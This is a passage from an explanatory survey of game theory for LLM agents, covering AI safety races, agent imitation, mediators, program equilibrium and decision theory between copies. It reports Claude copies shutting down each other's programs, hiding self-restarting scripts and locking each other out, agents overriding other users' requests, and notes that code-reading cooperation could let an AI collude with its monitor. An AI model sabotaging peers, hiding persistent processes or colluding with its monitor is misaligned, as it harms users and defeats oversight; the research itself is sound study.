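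The maximum risk determines what kind of game the whole race is. Suppose each company can only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. The expected payoffs are then:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Threshold for Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | None, Unsafe is dominant |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 68% |
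| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3% |

At the two higher risks, the race is a stag hunt. With a maximum risk of 60%, a company needs to be 68% sure that its rival will be safe for safety to be its better choice, almost the same threshold as in the running example. With a maximum risk of 90%, slight trust is enough.

But companies have more than these two options. If its rival is certain to stay safe, a company can choose Unsafe just once and win the prize with little danger. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, this is worth about 103, compared with 59 for staying safe. Safety is therefore hard to sustain unless the rival can respond, for instance by copying the company's last move.

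An evolutionary model that includes such copying strategies predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at the lowest risk level, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. This matches the thresholds in the table, since the population mostly chooses Safe only when Safe is risk-dominant.

The language models behaved differently from one another. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People in an earlier experiment averaged 56%. The models also responded so differently to the level of risk that a single curve could not describe them all.

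Some choices did follow the incentives. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. A company in last place has more reason to choose Unsafe, because it needs to catch up and faces a setback only if it goes on to win.

A model may also fail to understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. In one version of the story, it never chose Unsafe at any level of risk. An agent like this can look cautious without having weighed the danger, so its choices are weak evidence of which equilibrium it prefers. The researchers did not report the same full test for the newer models.

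### Hundreds of agents and the users who choose them

Users may change agents when they see that other people's agents earn more. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 512 users. Each user's agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and instructed to be either collective or selfish. The model had written the agent's strategy in advance and translated it into code, which made it practical to run thousands of games.

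The agents played three games of 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64. They could not communicate, and saw only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round. Afterwards each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer. The user copied the peer's model and instruction half the time if their payoffs were equal, and somewhat more often if the peer's was higher.

The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is the total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible and 100% is the highest.

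| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective agents, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to chance. If half of all agents are collective, on average one in 16 groups of four contains only collective agents. Such a group does very well, and other users copy its members. A group of 64 will almost never contain only collective agents.

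In the public goods game, group size also changes the incentive. Each contribution is doubled and shared equally, so the contributor gets back half of it in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Keeping the money is the dominant strategy in a single round at both sizes, but contributing costs almost twice as much in the larger group.

The collective risk game is different because it has a good equilibrium. Each agent can contribute 1 to help prevent a disaster, and everyone gains 2 if at least half contribute. If exactly half do, no contributor benefits from stopping, because it would save 1 but lose 2. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium. Groups of 64 would score 24% on the welfare scale if nobody contributed, and they actually scored 23%, so the agents almost always ended up in this second equilibrium.

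These results fit an equilibrium account well, though users, rather than agents, do the adjusting. Each user has a reason to choose the agent that earns more, but their combined choices make everyone worse off. The simulation leaves out habit, barriers to switching and users' concern for others. Varying the speed of imitation changed the numbers, but larger groups remained at greater risk of a bad outcome.

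### Steering a group with a mediator

A mediator can try to move a group to a better equilibrium by recommending it. In the running stag hunt, it could recommend stag to both agents, and each should comply if it is at least 2/3 sure that the other will. This approach depends on the agents' confidence, but it needs no funds because it leaves the payoffs unchanged, unlike insuring lone stag hunters.

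In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller to decide when to intervene. The controller was rewarded only for the group's welfare and had no access to the agents' internal workings. In classic matrix games, it did better than never intervening or always intervening, and about as well as the average mediator designed by hand for a particular game. It learned to intervene mainly in games where the agents had trouble coordinating on their own.

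The controller worked poorly with prompts that differed from those in its training, so a company that changes its agents' prompts might have to retrain the mediator. If the definition of welfare counted only sellers' profits, the mediator might help them collude.

### Shared budgets, food orders and codebases

In everyday tasks, agents have no payoff table and may not know that they are in a game. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four environments in which simulated users shared a resource, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody.

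Conflicting interests could produce this result, because a single agent can aim for the best total while separate agents may each favour their own user. Some agents did override other users' requests. But teams also stalled as they grew, and some agents made unsupported claims about other people.

The remedies that worked suggest that the two kinds of failure had different causes. Groups sharing a budget did better with a designated leader and clear priorities, as one would expect if the agents had trouble settling on one of several acceptable plans. In the food-ordering task, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. An agent that orders without reading its messages isn't playing a best response, so changing its incentives would be the wrong fix.

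Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have difficulty with peers that have their own goals. In one experiment, 45 agents shared a forum and the goal of finding vulnerabilities in 15 software projects. According to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the research by 冷眸 (2026), agents using the model Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities this way, while agents working separately found 21. The group produced about four times as much output and searched more widely. Within the same directories, both methods cost about the same per vulnerability.

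Agents that shared a goal did not always reach the right decision. 冷眸 reports that when each agent held only part of the information needed, even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. No agent gained from a wrong answer, so the groups erred because they failed to combine what their members knew.

新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes another experiment, which put three copies of a Claude model in direct conflict. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, but only one version could end up in use. At first, no agent knew about the others, and when their work disappeared, they assumed sabotage. They shut down each other's programs, wrote scripts that restarted themselves under harmless-looking names, and in some cases locked each other out of the system.

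Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents removed their hostile code, apologised and asked a human to decide. If each agent cared only about finishing its own task, the early fighting would be expected, but the truce would be harder to explain, because an agent that stops fighting may never finish. The truce makes sense if the agents also valued things their prompts did not mention, such as avoiding damage or leaving the decision to a person. An analyst who based the payoff matrix only on the prompts would have predicted the conflict but probably not the truce.

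## Do these concepts still apply when agents are copies or can read each other's code?

To check whether a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, we change one agent's strategy and hold the others fixed. But when the agents are programs, the others may not stay fixed. An agent that can read its partner's code can respond to a change in that code before either of them acts. If two agents are copies of the same program, anything that leads one to choose differently will probably have the same effect on the other.

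### Programs that read each other's code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Each program can read the other's source code before it picks an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs in the running example, two players who submit it get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, without contracts or outside payments. Defecting is still the dominant action, but switching to a program that defects makes the partner's program defect too.

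These programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. If two companies wrote such programs independently, the programs would almost certainly fail to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of these programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

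### Proving that a partner will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, whose choice depends on what its partner's code does rather than how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects.

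Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The proof that they cooperate uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, which says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The theorem is not trivial, because a proof system can't in general prove that everything it proves is true.

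Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". The argument, including the usual proof of Löb's theorem, goes like this:

1. If P is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's code.
2. Logicians can construct a sentence L that refers to itself and states, "If L is provable, then P is true."
3. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, and by step 1, P is true.
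4. Step 3 has shown that if L is provable, then P is true. This is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and it follows from L that P is true. The system has proved P, so both FairBots can find a proof and cooperate.

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if each checks every proof up to a sufficient length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compares it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds more generous. The argument above still works if "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so each CUPOD finds a proof that the other will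 defect.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the running game, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

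FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies.

### Simulating the partner

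Proofs are less promising for agents built on large neural networks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that proving anything about what such a network will do may be difficult or impossible. An agent could instead run its partner's program and copy the result, but two agents that did this would simulate each other forever.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies what the partner does. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies it. With ε = 5%, the chain averages 20 runs.

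Against this program, an agent that always defects gets an average of 1 + 4ε, or 1.2 when ε is 5%, so it does better by cooperating. But in the running game, always defecting beats always cooperating once ε exceeds 1/2, and defecting occasionally at random beats it once ε exceeds 1/3. Two such programs are therefore in equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBot, and with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a small chance of unconditional cooperation, so designers don't all have to choose the same method. However, none of these programs can establish cooperation with Tennenholtz's copy-matching program.

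Simulation becomes harder with three players, because each program simulates two others, which each simulate two more. Unless each program cooperates outright with a probability ε of at least 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many levels of simulation to run.

### Many equilibria again

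Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, which applies to games played once, unlike the folk theorem for repeated games. Players can get any combination of average payoffs that independent random choices can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates 60% of the time, and each program defects if the other's code departs from this arrangement. A averages 1.8 and B averages 3.8. A accepts this because it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. B could cooperate as little as 1/3 of the time, which would leave A with exactly 1. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

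Readable code does remove the fear of being exploited. Suppose designers choose between FairBot and a program that always defects:

| Program choice | FairBot | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

FairBot is never worse here, and it is better if there is any chance that the partner is also FairBot, so the threshold is zero. Likewise, in the stag hunt, a program that hunts stag only after proving that its partner will do so never hunts stag alone. An agent therefore needs no confidence in its partner to choose this program over "always hare", but it needs a confidence of 2/3 to hunt stag unconditionally.

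Designers can still disagree about the terms. One might submit a greedy program that cooperates 60% of the time, but only if the other program always cooperates. The other designer does better by accepting than by refusing, but if both submit greedy programs, each gets 1. This resembles the game of chicken, where each side wants the other to give way.

Duclaux and colleagues tested which equilibria a population of programs would reach, using eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection. They then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. Every population they sampled ended up fully cooperative, usually with a mix of DUPOC and less cautious cooperators.

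Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Under the alternative assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. This is far higher than the 17–30% of starting points from which simple learners end up hunting stag in the running stag hunt example, which is expected if conditional cooperators risk so little. But the result depends on which programs are available, and cooperation would probably be harder to establish in a population that starts with almost all defectors than in these random mixtures.

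Agents with different owners may learn only part of each other's code. In the same study, Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about a partner's identity that its program could resolve. When programs needed 80% confidence to cooperate, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. They regard this cooperation as a danger because it could let an AI system collude with the AI that monitors it.

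Letting agents read each other's code provably makes no difference to the pure equilibrium outcomes if players can always change what their programs do without the other side noticing. A company that publishes cooperative code therefore has to show that its agent runs that code. Tests on a few known inputs wouldn't be enough if the agent could recognise them and behave differently on others.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

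Language models could make these ideas more practical, because they can read and write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced nearly all names in the code with random strings. It must have followed the programs' logic rather than just recognising familiar names.

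In a second experiment, agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten rounds with the running payoffs. After each match, they could read their opponent's code and write a new program. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to use deception where it helped.

All three types generally earned most when paired with the cooperative agents. In a simulated population where more successful types spread, the starting mix determined whether the cooperative or the deceptive agents took over. In another game, where players collect coins on a grid, the pure payoff maximisers always took over. These results are only partly evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and later relied more on simple rules such as tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds,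 such a rule can punish defection without reading any code.

Language models have since become much better at formal proofs. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of proof code that Duclaux and colleagues used, and a computer checked every theorem. Proving how short programs will behave is therefore becoming practical, but this doesn't make it possible to prove what a language model itself will do.

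### When copies make the same choice

Two copies of an agent may make the same choice even if neither can read the other's code. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies play a single round without communicating. If they are deterministic and receive the same input, they choose the same action, so each gets 3 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect.

Real copies may differ, because language models choose their words partly at random and their prompts may vary. Suppose that whichever action an agent takes, its partner takes the same one with probability $q$. Given that the agent cooperates, it can expect $3q$. Given that it defects, it can expect $q + 5(1-q)$, or $5 - 4q$. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when

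$$3q > 5 - 4q, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

In the stag hunt, if the other agent hunts stag with probability $q$, an agent's expected payoff is $4q$ from hunting stag and $2q + 3(1-q) = 3 - q$ from hunting hare. Stag is therefore better when $q$ is above 3/5.

| $q$ | Cooperate | Defect | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
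| 5/7 (about 71%) | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A high rate of matching choices doesn't by itself show that $q$ is high, because choices can match often even when one agent's choice reveals nothing about the other's. If two unrelated agents each cooperate 90% of the time, their choices match 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But if one of them defects, the other is still 90% likely to cooperate, so defecting still has the higher expected payoff.

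This in turn depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose a model knows that it and its copies all cooperate at the same rate, either 95% or 5%, and considers the two equally likely. Its own choice is then strong evidence of which rate they share, and $q$ is about 90%. If it learns that the rate is 95%, its choice gives it no further evidence about its partner, provided the remaining randomness in their choices is independent.

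### Is evidence about a partner a reason to act?

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should use these conditional payoffs. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action by what it causes. The agent's choice doesn't affect what its copy does, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does, so the agent should defect. David Lewis defended this conclusion in 1979. On this view, cooperating would be evidence that the copy will cooperate too, but that isn't a reason to cooperate.

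According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Cooperating with a copy is good news because the copy has probably cooperated too. Barasz and colleagues quote J. V. Howard's comparison with two good students who are bound to reach the same answer when given the same sum. Defenders of this view also point out that agents who cooperate with their copies get 3, while those who defect get 1.

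A causal theorist can reply that each cooperator would have got 5 by defecting, because its partner was going to cooperate anyway. An evidential theorist can answer that with perfect copies, one never defects while the other cooperates. The umbrella comparison is also imperfect, because someone who has seen the forecast learns nothing more about the weather by deciding to take an umbrella, while an agent may not know what its copy will do until it finishes the reasoning they share.

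Both sides have to consider that the partner may reason differently. Ken Binmore, a game theorist who rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, argued that a rational player can't simply assume its opponent thinks as it does. An agent that overestimates how strongly its opponent's choice correlates with its own may cooperate with a defector and get nothing.

The dispute matters less when someone is designing the agents. A designer who writes one program for both copies causes both of their choices, so even a causal decision theorist should have the program cooperate. Such a theorist also has a reason to submit FairBot when partners can read each other's code, because submitting it causes some partners to cooperate.

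Causal and evidential decision theory can also agree more often in the stag hunt, since neither action is dominant. A causal agent can treat its own leaning towards stag as evidence that its copy leans the same way. If this makes it more than 2/3 confident that its copy will hunt stag, both theories recommend stag. If the agent has no leaning and thinks its copy is equally likely to choose either action, causal theory recommends hare, while evidential theory recommends stag if $q$ is above 3/5.

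### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a theory of learning agents that reason evidentially. An ordinary Bayesian agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions. The paper's "embedded" agents also predict their own actions, because they model themselves as part of the world. They can therefore treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents, such as other versions of the same base model, will choose.

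In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent plays a best response given its own beliefs, including how it thinks its choices correlate with those of others. If every agent believes that its choice carries no information about the others' choices, this reduces to an ordinary subjective equilibrium, in which defecting is the only best response in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The paper proves that embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

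Copies may still fail to cooperate because, as in an ordinary subjective equilibrium, agents can stay wrong about actions they never take. Suppose two identical agents have always defected, and each is now certain that the other defects whenever it does. Each gets 1 if both defect, 3 if both cooperate, and 0 if it cooperates alone. If each believes there is less than a 1/3 chance that the other would cooperate if it did, both will keep defecting, even if the other would be certain to cooperate.

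The paper's idealised agents start with a bias towards expecting other agents to be similar to them. They give higher prior probability to worlds with shorter descriptions, and a world where two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. But these agents consider every computable world, which no real system could do.

### Do language models respond to correlation?

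Za and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate with copies because they recognise themselves or because they expect their choices to match. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. When choices were correlated, the models cooperated as much with strangers as with copies, so they seem to have been responding to the correlation, and a shared identity added little.

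The result is consistent with evidential reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models calculate conditional payoffs. Reading that two agents think alike might just make cooperation seem more appropriate. A sharper test would vary the stated value of $q$ and check whether models switch to cooperation near 5/7 in the prisoner's dilemma and to stag near 3/5 in the stag hunt.

Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. The instruction may be ambiguous in games against a copy, because causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what is rational there, but differences in training could also explain the result. A designer can't assume that adding the instruction to a prompt will move an agent towards the Nash equilibrium.
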